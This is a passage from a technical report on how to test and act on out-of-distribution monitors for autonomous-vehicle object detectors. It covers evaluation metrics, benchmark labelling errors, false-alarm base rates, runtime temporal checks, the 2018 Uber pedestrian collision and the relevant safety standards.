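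They also acknowledge that their proposed form of guarantee is weaker than a proof that no failure can occur, and that practical methods for tightly bounding the probability of failure are missing. A better formula would not be enough for unknown objects, because the bound would still need a representative sample.

Deterministic proofs suit claims about the network, such as the range of outputs that can follow from accepted activations, because the developer can examine the complete network. Statistical bounds suit false alarms on ordinary roads, because recordings of those roads are plentiful. Neither currently provides a credible limit on the share of unknown objects that a monitor will miss. A developer can report a miss rate for a named collection of objects, with a confidence interval, but should not present it as the miss rate on the road.

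## Testing the monitor

The miss rate a developer reports for a set of objects depends on which of them the test counts. The standard box benchmark, which Du and colleagues built from driving scenes and photo collections, counts only objects that the detector draws a box around. Labelling errors in the benchmark also make monitors look worse than they are, while differences between the photo collections make some look better than they are.

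### What AUROC and FPR95 leave out

Both metrics cover only the detector's final boxes, so an OoD image for which the detector outputs no boxes affects neither metric. Montoya and colleagues measured how often this happens.

| Detector | Training data | OpenImages with no box | MS-COCO with no box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | PASCAL-VOC | 27.4% | 35.8% |
| Faster R-CNN with VOS | PASCAL-VOC | 24.1% | 32.6% |
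| Faster R-CNN | BDD100K | 59.2% | 45.3% |
| Faster R-CNN with VOS | BDD100K | 53.7% | 40.4% |

An AUROC for the ordinary BDD100K detector on OpenImages therefore covers only about 41% of the images. Researchers who study open-set detection use metrics that count every labelled unknown object, and Montoya and colleagues introduced them to monitor evaluation.

Suppose ten street frames contain 20 labelled unknown objects, one of them the mattress. The detector draws boxes on eight of the objects and misses the other 12. The monitor flags five of the eight boxes as unknown and accepts the other three as cars. It also flags five other boxes, three on real cars and two on stretches of road where the annotators marked nothing.

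- Unknown recall is the share of all labelled unknown objects that the system boxes and flags as unknown. Here it is 5/20, or 25%.
- Unknown precision is the share of flagged boxes that lie on a labelled unknown object. Here it is 5/10, or 50%.
- Normalised open-set error (nOSE) is the share of all labelled unknown objects that the system boxes but reports as a trained class. Here it is 3/20, or 15%.

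A match again requires an intersection over union of 0.5. Unknown recall and nOSE have the same denominator, so subtracting both from 100% gives the share of ignored objects, here 60%.

Now suppose the developer raises the detector's confidence threshold, and the three objects reported as cars lose their boxes. The monitor itself doesn't change.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Boxed unknown objects that the monitor accepts | 3 of 8 (37.5%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
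| nOSE | 15% | 0% |
| Unknown recall | 25% | 25% |
| Ignored objects | 60% | 75% |

FPR95 measures the quantity in the first row, which falls to zero although the system finds no additional objects. The planner even loses three boxes that had at least marked the space as occupied. nOSE also improves, so it is informative only alongside recall.

### Near, far and farther objects

Montoya and colleagues built their benchmark, FindMeIfYouCan, by cleaning the standard benchmark's OoD images and adding new pictures for the PASCAL-VOC half. They sorted the new pictures by how closely the objects resemble the trained classes. "Near" images show objects such as zebras, which resemble horses, or beds, which resemble couches. "Far" images show objects that lack such a resemblance. The images for the BDD100K detector form a third group, "farther", because their CLIP vectors differ most from those of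 the training data. The six sets hold 7,767 images in total.

The table shows how the energy score performed on an ordinary Faster R-CNN with the MS-COCO images. The ignored share is what remains after subtracting the other two shares.

| Split | Training data | Unknown recall | nOSE | Ignored | Unknown precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | PASCAL-VOC | 24.8% | 16.0% | 59.2% | 75.9% | 86.5% |
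| Far | PASCAL-VOC | 9.9% | 9.8% | 80.3% | 66.3% | 82.3% |
| Farther | BDD100K | 3.0% | 2.0% | 95.0% | 22.9% | 72.4% |

Average unknown recall across detectors was about 14% for near objects. For farther objects, it was about 3% with scores that use the class outputs and about 9% with scores that use only features.

Near objects are easier to find because a detector draws boxes only around what passes its objectness and confidence filters, both learned from the trained classes. A zebra passes because it has the outline and legs of a horse. An object that resembles nothing in the training data usually gets no box. An image classifier has no such filter, which may be why near objects are harder than far ones for it to detect.

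The detector boxes a zebra because it resembles a horse, and that resemblance also raises its "horse" logit, so the system can report it as a horse. But much of the higher nOSE for near objects comes from the detector boxing more of them (40.8%, compared with 19.7% of far objects). With the energy score, the monitor wrongly accepted 39% of the boxed near objects and 50% of the boxed far ones. Other scores show no consistent difference, so these data don't establish that near objects are harder to judge once boxed.

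The filter also limits how many unknown objects a monitor can find, whichever score it uses. For the BDD100K detector on MS-COCO images, unknown recall and nOSE add up to about 5% for every score that Montoya and colleagues tried, so even a perfect monitor would find only about one unknown object in twenty. The best score, LaRD, averages a hidden layer's features inside each box, much as PLUM does. Its AUROC was 96.6% on MS-COCO and 97.7% on OpenImages, but its unknown recall was 4.2% and 3.4%. Replacing the maximum softmax probability with LaRD raised AUROC on MS-COCO by 16.6 points and unknown recall by 2.3 points.

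Changing the detector seemed to help far more. With RT-DETR trained on BDD100K, a Mahalanobis score reached an unknown recall of 25.0% on MS-COCO and 14.9% on OpenImages. However, Montoya and colleagues started from a version of RT-DETR already trained to detect the MS-COCO classes, which covered many of the "unknown" objects. The gain may therefore not carry over to objects that are new to the network.

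AUROC and FPR95 have some predictive value. Across all the experiments, they correlated with unknown recall, nOSE and the average precision for unknown objects, with absolute coefficients between 0.56 and 0.70. Montoya and colleagues found no correlation with unknown precision, so neither metric helps predict how many flagged boxes will contain nothing of interest.

### Missing labels

Missing labels distort open-set metrics. Suppose the two flagged boxes on unmarked road in the invented example each contain a flattened carton that the annotators overlooked. The test then counted two correct flags as errors. With complete labels, precision would rise from 5/10 to 7/10, and recall from 25% to 7/22, or 32%. Overlooked objects that the detector also missed would lower the true recall. Ten of them would reduce it to 7/32, or 22%.

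Montoya and colleagues keep AUROC and FPR95 alongside the new metrics because these two can be computed without boxes around the unknown objects. However, both require that no OoD image contain objects from the trained classes, and the standard benchmark doesn't meet that condition.

### Cars in the OoD images and camels in the ID images

Du and colleagues checked their OoD images by hand, but later audits found many objects of trained classes in them. Montoya and colleagues counted 106 images with people or parts of people, 142 with dining tables and 4 with other trained classes. Annotators had often labelled the forks, glasses and food but not the table underneath. The driving half of the benchmark was less affected because "dining table" is a class only in PASCAL-VOC. Cleaning the driving half removed 73 of its 3,641 images.

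Wu and colleagues checked the OpenImages part with a detector that recognises more than 500 classes. They found 220 objects of trained classes in 104 of the 1,852 images. That count equals 12.75% of the PASCAL-VOC detector's detections on the set and 13.77% of the BDD100K detector's.

When supposedly OoD test images contain in-distribution objects, the benchmark counts a monitor's correct acceptances as mistakes. Suppose a detector reports 100 boxes on such images, and 14 of them are on real cars, an in-distribution class. The monitor correctly accepts 13 of the cars and wrongly accepts 20 of the other 86 boxes. The benchmark records an error rate of 33% (33 of 100), although the true rate is 23% (20 of 86). Wu and colleagues estimate that this miscounting raised FPR95 by 9.85 points for PASCAL-VOC and 5.58 points for BDD100K.

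The opposite error occurs in the ID images, where Wu and colleagues found unlabelled camels and penguins.

| ID test set | Images with an unknown object | Unknown objects | ID objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | 1,652 of 10,000 (16.52%) | 8,129 | 185,945 |
| PASCAL-VOC | 430 of 4,952 (8.69%) | 746 | 12,648 |

This error shifts the alarm threshold. Suppose a test set has 100 boxes that supposedly show ID objects, but the four with the lowest scores show unknown objects. A threshold that accepts 95 boxes rejects those four and one real ID object. If the developer removes the four, 96 boxes remain, and a threshold that accepts at least 95% of them can reject four real ID objects. The corrected threshold is stricter and will catch more unknown objects elsewhere, so the uncorrected one makes the monitor look weaker than it is.

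Both sets of counts are estimates because Wu and colleagues used pretrained detectors, which make mistakes. The counts for BDD100K also depend on what the detector marks as an object. A street scene contains many things outside the ten trained classes, but only those the tested detector draws a box around can change the threshold.

Wu and colleagues name unusual members of the trained classes, such as birds with rare shapes or colours, as another cause of high FPR95. Removing them from the PASCAL-VOC test lowered FPR95 on OpenImages from 53.8% to 44.7% for nearest neighbours and from 53.1% to 44.8% for BAM. This correction is harder to justify than the others, because these objects still belong to the trained classes and a vehicle will meet similar cases in traffic, perhaps a cyclist towing a trailer. The method for finding them also came from work on the nearest-neighbour score, so it probably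 removed the images on which that score does badly. Wu and colleagues recommend reporting results with and without the unusual objects, but for a vehicle the result that includes them matters more.

### Recognising the photo collection instead of the object

The errors above make results look worse than they should. Differences between the ID and OoD collections make them look too good, because a monitor can score well by recognising which collection an image came from.

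*Incremental Object-Based Novelty Detection with Feedback Loop* (Caldarella, Ricci and Aljundi, 2023) tests novelty detection with a detector trained on PASCAL-VOC. In the usual test, the in-distribution objects come from PASCAL-VOC and the unknown ones from MS-COCO. The paper adds a test in which both come from MS-COCO, which labels all 20 PASCAL-VOC classes and 60 others.

| Score | AUROC, two collections | AUROC, MS-COCO only | FPR95, two collections | FPR95, MS-COCO only |
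|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 78.5% | 74.1% | 74.3% | 81.6% |
| Energy | 77.6% | 76.0% | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| Highest logit | 77.7% | 76.0% | 63.9% | 69.6% |
| VOS | 87.5% | 74.4% | 49.1% | 81.7% |

VOS, which trains on artificial outliers, scores almost 10 points of AUROC higher than the energy score in the usual test, but 1.5 points lower when only the class is new. Caldarella and colleagues conclude that training on artificial outliers does not generalise to the second case.

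When Lee and colleagues took the ID detections from MS-COCO too, as in their test of SAFE, however, VOS's AUROC changed by only 0.1 points. They counted only ID detections that matched a labelled object of the predicted class, while Caldarella and colleagues divided MS-COCO themselves and may have ended up with harder ID and OOD cases. VOS's advantage is therefore fragile, but it isn't clear that recognising the collection explains it.

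Lee and colleagues tested SAFE for this shortcut more directly with a background-box check, which scores patches where the detector reported nothing. If the AUROC on these patches is well above or below 50%, the score separates the two sets of images without using a detected object.

The table gives the largest distance from 50% across the four pairings of ID and OoD data, the change in AUROC when the ID objects also come from MS-COCO, and the highest false-alarm rate in any group of BDD100K boxes with similar size and border contact. PLUM ranks boxes within these groups, while the other scores use one threshold that accepts 95% of all ID boxes.

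| Score | Background boxes, points from 50% | Change when ID objects come from MS-COCO | Highest false-alarm rate in a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 6.4 | +2.1 | 46.0% |
| Energy | 15.4 | −1.2 | 52.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 26.7 | +3.4 | 13.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 8.6 | −2.0 | 22.7% |
| SAFE | 43.5 | −28.4 | 24.1% |
| VOS | 13.1 | +0.1 | 66.8% |
| PLUM | 23.5 | −0.6 | 5.8% |

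PLUM's 23.5 points above chance come from pairing PASCAL-VOC with OpenImages, where it scored an AUROC of 73.5% on background boxes alone. On detections in the same pairing, it reached 94.5%. Part of that 94.5% probably reflects differences between the two datasets, though subtracting one figure from the other would not show how much the objects contribute.

This check can mislead because a box that overlaps no detection can still contain an object the detector missed, and detectors miss most unknown objects. Some "background" boxes in OoD images therefore probably contain objects the monitor should flag, and flagging them correctly would move the AUROC away from 50%. Testers could reduce this problem by also excluding every labelled object, although unlabelled ones would remain.

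Even a cleaned benchmark usually keeps known and unknown objects in separate images. *FindMeIfYouCan* does this, so it can't test whether a monitor flags a mattress while still accepting the parked cars around it. *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection* (2022) describes a test closer to traffic, in which MS-COCO images with unknown objects may also contain objects from the known PASCAL-VOC classes. One version varies the number of unknown classes, and another varies the number of images that contain them. The images are everyday photographs rather than street scenes, but the same design would work with road recordings.

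### Testing changed appearance

*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes new objects from style changes, such as different lighting, and notes that a network cannot be guaranteed to be robust to either. Style changes are much easier to test because software can generate them from ordinary recordings.

Among nine widely used monitors, those based on distance perform best and most consistently on simulated and real driving images altered with three kinds of artificial weather and four adversarial attacks. Monitors that estimate probability density perform nearly as well. Those that reconstruct the image or use generative adversarial networks, which learn by imitating the training data, vary more and become less reliable under attack. This ranking broadly agrees with the results for driving boxes, where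 distances also beat scores from the class outputs. But the ranking applies to altered versions of ordinary images, so the top monitor could still accept a clear image with a mattress in the lane.

Weather and new objects also need testing together, since a monitor may detect a mattress in sunshine but miss it in fog. *ClimaOoD* (2025) tests pixel monitors on synthetic scenes that place unusual objects in different weather, lighting and road types. All four methods did worse in adverse conditions. For one of them, AUROC on city streets fell only from 98.1% to 97.8%. The largest losses came in tunnels and at night, where average precision fell by 3 to 5 points. A developer who looked only at AUROC in the city scenes might therefore underestimate the effect of bad weather.

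### A test procedure

These problems suggest the following order of work for a developer who has a detector, a monitor and a test vehicle.

1. **Separate new classes from changed appearance.** Record four kinds of scene with the vehicle's own cameras: ordinary objects in ordinary conditions, ordinary objects in fog or darkness, unknown objects in ordinary conditions, and unknown objects in fog or darkness. For the unknown objects, film the same street with and without the mattress, so that the monitor can't succeed by recognising the camera or the location. Report each kind separately. In fog, also record whether the detector still finds the cars, because an alarm may be unnecessary if it does.

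2. **Fix every threshold on ID data.** This applies to the detector's confidence threshold as well as the monitor's alarm threshold, since the first decides which objects the second can ever judge. Inspect the lowest-scoring ID boxes by hand before setting the alarm threshold. With 2,000 calibration boxes and a 5% level, about 100 boxes fall below it, so checking the lowest 200 covers the part that matters most. Remove unknown objects that annotators missed, but keep unusual cars. Then measure the false-alarm rate on new ID journeys and leave the thresholds alone once testing on unknown objects begins. "False alarms at 95% recall", the usual metric for pixels and laser points, doesn't follow this rule. Its threshold depends on the anomalies in the test, which a developer can't know in advance.

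3. **Count every unknown object.** Label all of them in the test scenes, including those the detector ignores, and report how many the system flagged, confused and ignored. Give the number of false alarms per frame or per hour as well, because a system that flags everything it boxes has an nOSE of zero. If the vehicle also has a pixel or LiDAR monitor, report how many ignored objects that monitor recovers. AUROC is still useful for comparing two scores on the same boxes.

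4. **Report by size and distance.** A carton 20 centimetres wide at 10 metres and a crate one metre wide at 50 metres cover the same width in the image, but the vehicle has much less time to react to the carton. Image size mainly affects whether the system can recognise an object, and distance determines whether recognising it still helps. For PLUM on PASCAL-VOC with MS-COCO, AUROC was 84.8% for boxes under 112 pixels and 94.2% for boxes of 224 to 448 pixels, both away from the image border. The overall figure of 91.5% hides this difference. In the invented example, suppose eight of the 20 unknown objects lie within 20 metres, and these include all five that the system flags. Recall is then 62.5% within 20 metres and zero beyond. For an object that the vehicle approaches over many frames, the most useful single result is the distance at which the system first flags it and keeps flagging it.

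## Acting on an alarm in a moving vehicle

An alarm makes a vehicle safer only if the vehicle responds while it still has room to do so. The developer has to decide in advance how the planner will treat each kind of alarm, based on how far away the object is and how likely the alarm is to be false.

### Five possible responses

| Response | Alarm it requires | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
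| Treat the region as an obstacle | One with a location: a box, a group of pixels or laser points | A needless swerve or stop |
| Slow down | Any, including one for the whole frame | Lost time and some risk from traffic behind |
| Check with another sensor | One with a location | A short delay |
| Stop in a safe place | Any that persists | A stationary vehicle, perhaps in a bad spot |
| Record the data | Any | Storage and a reviewer's time |

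When the detector reports the mattress as a car, the planner can keep the box but discard the label, so it no longer predicts that the object will drive off. If the alarm covers the whole frame, the planner can usually only slow down at first, but this shortens the braking distance. A vehicle that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 7 metres from 30 km/h.

A second sensor can confirm an obstacle more safely than it can rule one out. Laser points 20 centimetres above the road support the alarm, but a lack of points at 50 metres may only mean that the beams passed over a mattress on the road. Stopping is also difficult, because the vehicle needs working perception to reach the hard shoulder. If thick fog caused the alarm, the vehicle must find a place to stop in that fog.

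Slowing down can be too weak a response to an alarm. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, recalled 3,791 vehicles in May 2026 because they might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, an empty vehicle detected water that it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". The failure was in the vehicle's response rather than its perception. As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its vehicles away from places and times with a high risk of flooding, in effect narrowing their operational design domain.

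The planner must also weigh alarms against other hazards. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes vehicles that drove into motorway construction zones in April and May 2026. In the April events, the vehicles did not recognise ramp closure signs. On 18 May, seven vehicles drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. The filing attributes this to a failure to recognise the zone, to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or to both. The new software improves recognition and changes the priorities. It also slows the vehicle when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, so the planner can act before the zone is confirmed.

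### What a delay costs

Cheng and colleagues stress the delay between a perception error and its detection by a monitor, because the vehicle keeps moving in the meantime. At 120 km/h, a vehicle travels 33.3 metres per second, or 3.3 metres per frame at 10 frames per second. If a monitor waits three frames before raising an alarm, the vehicle travels another 10 metres.

Travelling another ten metres before braking can cause a collision. Braking at 5 m/s² from 120 km/h takes 111 metres. If the monitor first flags the mattress at 115 metres and the vehicle brakes at once, it stops 4 metres short. If it waits for three frames, it has 105 metres left and hits the mattress at 28 km/h. It is still moving this fast because a braking vehicle loses more speed per metre as it slows.

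At shorter range, the late detection adds more to the impact speed than the wait does. If the monitor first flags the mattress at 50 metres, the limit of the STU evaluation for LiDAR, the vehicle hits it at 89 km/h with immediate braking and at 96 km/h after a three-frame wait. At motorway speeds, a developer would gain more from a monitor that works at 115 metres than from a faster one that works at 50 metres. The calculation leaves out the monitor's computing time and the time the brakes take to build up pressure.

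### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 1 box in 10,000 contains an unknown object, and that a monitor catches 80% of these boxes and raises false alarms on 5% of the others. Among a million boxes, 100 contain unknown objects and 999,900 do not. The monitor correctly flags 80 and falsely flags 49,995. The share of its alarms that are right is therefore

80 / (80 + 49,995) = 0.16%.

With a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, which would look respectable in a benchmark table, only about one alarm in 626 (0.16%) is real. Detecting every unknown object would raise that share to only 0.2%. For half of the alarms to be real, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to 0.008%, or 1 box in 12,500.

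At twenty boxes per frame and ten frames per second, this monitor raises ten false alarms every second. No planner could brake for each of them, and needless braking is dangerous when other vehicles follow closely. The alarms can instead trigger recording for later review. If a reviewer spends two seconds on each alarm, finding one unknown object takes about 21 minutes, which a developer may well accept in return for rare training data.

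One remedy is to limit false alarms per frame, and another is to require agreement between frames. The table applies when the monitor judges the same object three times and its errors in different frames are independent.

| Rule | Unknown objects flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame | 80% | 5% | 0.16% |
| At least two of three frames | 89.6% | 0.73% | 1.2% |
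| All three frames | 51.2% | 0.0125% | 29% |

Requiring an alarm in all three frames makes it far more credible, but the monitor then misses almost half of the unknown objects. Real errors are also not independent from frame to frame. The three-frame rule filters out flicker and sensor noise, but a familiar object that looks unusual, such as the oddly painted bus described earlier, can cause a false alarm in every frame. If all false alarms repeat this way, the rule removes none of them.

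A developer can therefore make the response stronger as the evidence grows. A single alarm might only start a recording and direct another sensor to the region, while a second could make the vehicle reduce throttle. The vehicle would brake hard only after several consistent alarms or a LiDAR return from a solid object in the lane. Reducing throttle early also recovers some of the stopping distance lost while waiting for more evidence.

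### Rules about consecutive frames

Checks across frames can also examine the detector's output directly, using a tracker, which links boxes from frame to frame and gives each object an identity. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that checks temporal-logic formulas on this output while the vehicle drives. Ordinary temporal logic works with a fixed set of signals, but the number of objects on a street can change from frame to frame. PerceMon's logic therefore includes "for every object" and "there is an object", and it can refer to classes, confidences and the overlap of boxes.

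They tested two properties. The first requires consistent detection:

confidence above 0.8, and box away from the image edges → same object in the previous frame with confidence above 0.7.

The condition about edges prevents alarms when objects enter or leave the picture. If the detector reports the mattress as a car with a confidence of 0.85 but detected nothing there in the previous frame, the property fails and the monitor raises an alarm. The property does not apply if the confidence stays at 0.62. If it stays at 0.85, the property holds, so the monitor raises no alarm for a mistake that persists across frames.

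A correct detection can also trigger an alarm. For example, a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van appears in the middle of the image without a match in the previous frame. The planner must not respond to this alarm by ignoring her bounding box.

The second property requires smooth movement. An object's box must share at least 30% of its area with its box in the previous frame, so a box 100 pixels wide can move sideways by at most 70 pixels. Small boxes can break this rule when the vehicle turns. In an image 1,000 pixels wide that covers 60 degrees, a turn of 30 degrees per second shifts distant objects by about 50 pixels per frame, which is more than the width of a distant pedestrian.

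Formulas like these are easy to get wrong. As printed, the second one requires only that the other frame contain an object whose box overlaps *if* it has the same identity. Any object with a different identity meets this condition, so the property can never fail in a frame with several objects. The formula should use "and" instead of "if".

Balakrishnan and colleagues ran the tool with a YOLO detector in the CARLA simulator, in scenes with a cyclist on a dark road and a half-hidden pedestrian. They measured computing time but did not measure how many errors the properties caught.

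| Average number of objects | Consistent detection | Smooth movement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.007 ms | 0.007 ms |
| 5 | 0.014 ms | 0.023 ms |
| 10 | 0.54 ms | 0.63 ms |

All of these times are negligible, but they rise quickly as objects are added. The computing time is exponential in the number of object variables in a formula. With two variables, ten objects give 100 pairs to check, and with four variables, fifty objects give 6.25 million combinations. Between five and ten objects, the measured times grew by a factor of about 30, faster than the number of pairs. If that factor held for every doubling, forty objects would take about half a second. The tests stopped at ten objects, so a developer should time the formulas on crowded streets.

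Richer logics have the same trade-off. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) adds ways to describe positions and regions, and notes that checking the formulas can take a lot of computation, both on recordings and during driving. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) apply formulas directly to a network's learned features instead of to a list of objects. Such a formula could in principle respond to an object that the detector misses, but the researchers tested the method on robots that handle objects, not on vehicles.

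### Comparing boxes with the training labels and the last frame

An engineer has to write PerceMon's rules by hand. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions*, derive one of their two checks from the labels in the training data. Like the activation monitors described earlier, it stores a simple set that encloses everything seen in training, but the set describes labelled boxes and not neurons:

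1. Divide the image into regions. For KITTI images of 1242 by 375 pixels, they used a grid of 9 by 6, or 54 regions.
2. For each class and region, record whether any training object had its centre there, and the smallest and largest size of those that did.
3. In the vehicle, report an abnormal location if no training object of the predicted class was ever centred in that region, and an abnormal size if the box is outside the recorded range.

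In one example, the detector labelled a traffic light as a van, and the label failed the monitor's check because no van in that region of the image had ever been so small. The mattress could fail the same check, because a box low in the image usually belongs to a nearby object, and a nearby car is much taller than 20 centimetres. The check can also cover sequences of frames, so it can report an object that vanishes in the middle of the image.

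The other check detects changes of class. A standard tracker links only objects of the same class, so if the detector relabels a car as a van, the tracker treats this as one object disappearing and another appearing. The monitor instead tracks objects with their classes hidden and collects every new box within a distance δ of an object's expected position. It then restores the classes and reports a "label flip" if none of these boxes has the object's old class.

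If the tracker's error never exceeds δ, an object whose class has not changed causes no alarm, provided the detector still draws a box around it. Chen and colleagues state that the same condition guarantees that the monitor will detect label flips, but this can fail when objects are close together. If the detector changes its label for the mattress from "car" to "truck" while a parked car lies within δ, the monitor finds a "car" among the candidates and raises no alarm. A larger δ protects better against false alarms but hides more real flips, especially on crowded streets.

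To measure how many errors the checks catch, they altered correct labels at random.

| Error | Inserted | Found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal location | 34 | 27 | 5 |
| Abnormal size | 50 | 47 | 6 |
| Lost object | 112 | 109 | 10 |
| Label flip | 180 | 180 | 2 |

They then ran the monitor on the output of a Faster R-CNN in five KITTI recordings and checked each alarm by hand. In total, 685 of 786 alarms (87%) were correct. This is far higher than the 0.16% in the calculation above because the monitor was detecting something much more common. Lost objects alone accounted for 486 of the correct alarms. The result is not evidence that 87% of alarms about unknown objects would be correct, and it does not cover errors that raised no alarm.

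The monitor took an average of 39 to 72 milliseconds per frame, depending on the recording, and 155 milliseconds on the slowest frame. At ten frames per second, a new image arrives every 100 milliseconds. Tracking takes most of the processing time. Chen and colleagues suggest a simpler tracker or a time limit after which the monitor stops processing the frame, but a time limit would tend to skip the check when the street is busiest.

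Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) extend the work in *Runtime Monitoring Abnormalities in Object Detection With Spatial and Temporal Abstractions*. They call the check on location and size a spatial abstraction and the check on consecutive frames a temporal one. In tests on public datasets with open-source detectors, the extended version found most of the abnormal outputs.

### Detected for 5.6 seconds: the Uber collision

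On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle of Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. In its final report, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the driving system recorded. The vehicle was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h).

| Seconds before impact | Class assigned | Predicted path |
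|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Neighbouring lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the vehicle's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the vehicle's lane |

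The recorded speeds imply that the vehicle was about 110 metres away when it first detected her. Braking at 5 m/s² would have stopped it in about 39 metres. It did not brake, because none of the paths it predicted for her crossed its own until the last moments.

The system predicted an object's motion from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane. Each time the system changed her class, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not detect that she had been moving steadily towards the vehicle's lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

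The system labelled unknown objects "other", so it already had the output that an OoD monitor is meant to provide. But it assigned these objects no goal, treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the vehicle's path. Labelling the woman "other" therefore weakened the system's response. A planner should keep an object's measured positions and speed when its class changes, and should consider a wider range of paths when the class is uncertain.

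A check for label flips could have raised its first alarm 5.2 seconds before impact, when the class changed from "vehicle" to "other". That would have left ample time to slow down, but the vehicle would have done so only if its planner had a response to the alarm.

When the system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and waited for the operator to act. The vehicle travelled about 19 metres in that second. Uber told investigators that it had introduced the delay to prevent extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms. The system did not warn the operator when the delay began, and she had been looking down for most of the previous six seconds.

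After the delay, the system calculated that it could not avoid the collision within its braking limits. Deceleration could rise by at most 5 m/s² each second, so reaching the maximum of 7 m/s² would have taken 1.4 seconds, longer than the time left when the emergency began. The system was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the speed of an impact, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. The vehicle was still travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) just before it hit her.

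An independent braking system might have prevented the pedestrian's death. The car's factory-fitted emergency braking was switched off during automated driving, partly because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's. In Volvo's simulations of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulations assumed ideal sensors. After the crash, Uber changed its system to keep an object's track history when its classification changes and to brake as hard as the system's limits allow even if a collision is unavoidable.

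### Safety standards and the safety case

ISO 21448, published in 2022, is one of three documents that shape how developers argue that such a vehicle is safe. It covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. Schotschneider and colleagues adopt its concept of a functional insufficiency, a weakness inherent in the system that may lead to a hazard. A detector that misses a mattress is an example. The standard distinguishes hazardous scenarios known to the developer from those nobody has yet identified, and calls for evidence that the remaining risk from both is acceptably low. It also calls for developers to keep watching for new hazards once the vehicles are in use.

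ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) addresses AI components in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements, training data, testing, and measures during operation, which include run-time monitors. UL 4600, whose third edition appeared in 2023, calls for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe for its intended use. It leaves the choice of technology to the developer. Chen and colleagues note that clause 8.5.2 of UL 4600 mentions the need to calibrate confidence values, but that calibration with guaranteed error bounds is hard in driving because nobody knows the distribution of real traffic.

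None of the three documents sets a maximum share of unknown objects that a monitor may miss. The developer has to propose a limit and defend it. A monitor can contribute several kinds of evidence:

- The false-alarm rate on complete journeys, together with what the vehicle did after each alarm. A safety case must count needless braking as a hazard.
- The miss rate for a named set of unknown objects, by distance, with a confidence interval.
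- Conditional guarantees, such as a proof about the outputs that can follow from accepted activations, with the condition stated.
- A record of unfamiliar scenes from the road, which turns unidentified hazards into known ones that the developer can test.

Reviewers can also use the record to estimate how much remains undiscovered. Suppose they find 200 unknown objects among the recorded alarms, and 30 of them belong to kinds that appear only once. The standard Good-Turing estimate divides 30 by 200, so about 15% of the next unknown objects can be expected to be of a kind not yet on the list. If this figure falls as the fleet covers more distance, the list is becoming more complete. The estimate covers only objects that the monitor flags, and it has to start again when the vehicles move to a new city.

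Schotschneider and colleagues note that adding a monitor to a frozen detector leaves an already certified network unchanged, so the developer does not have to repeat the network's approval. They also insist that monitoring cannot replace rigorous testing before release. In a safety case, the developer should therefore justify the detector by its own test results and credit the monitor only with failures that it demonstrably catches early enough for the vehicle to respond.
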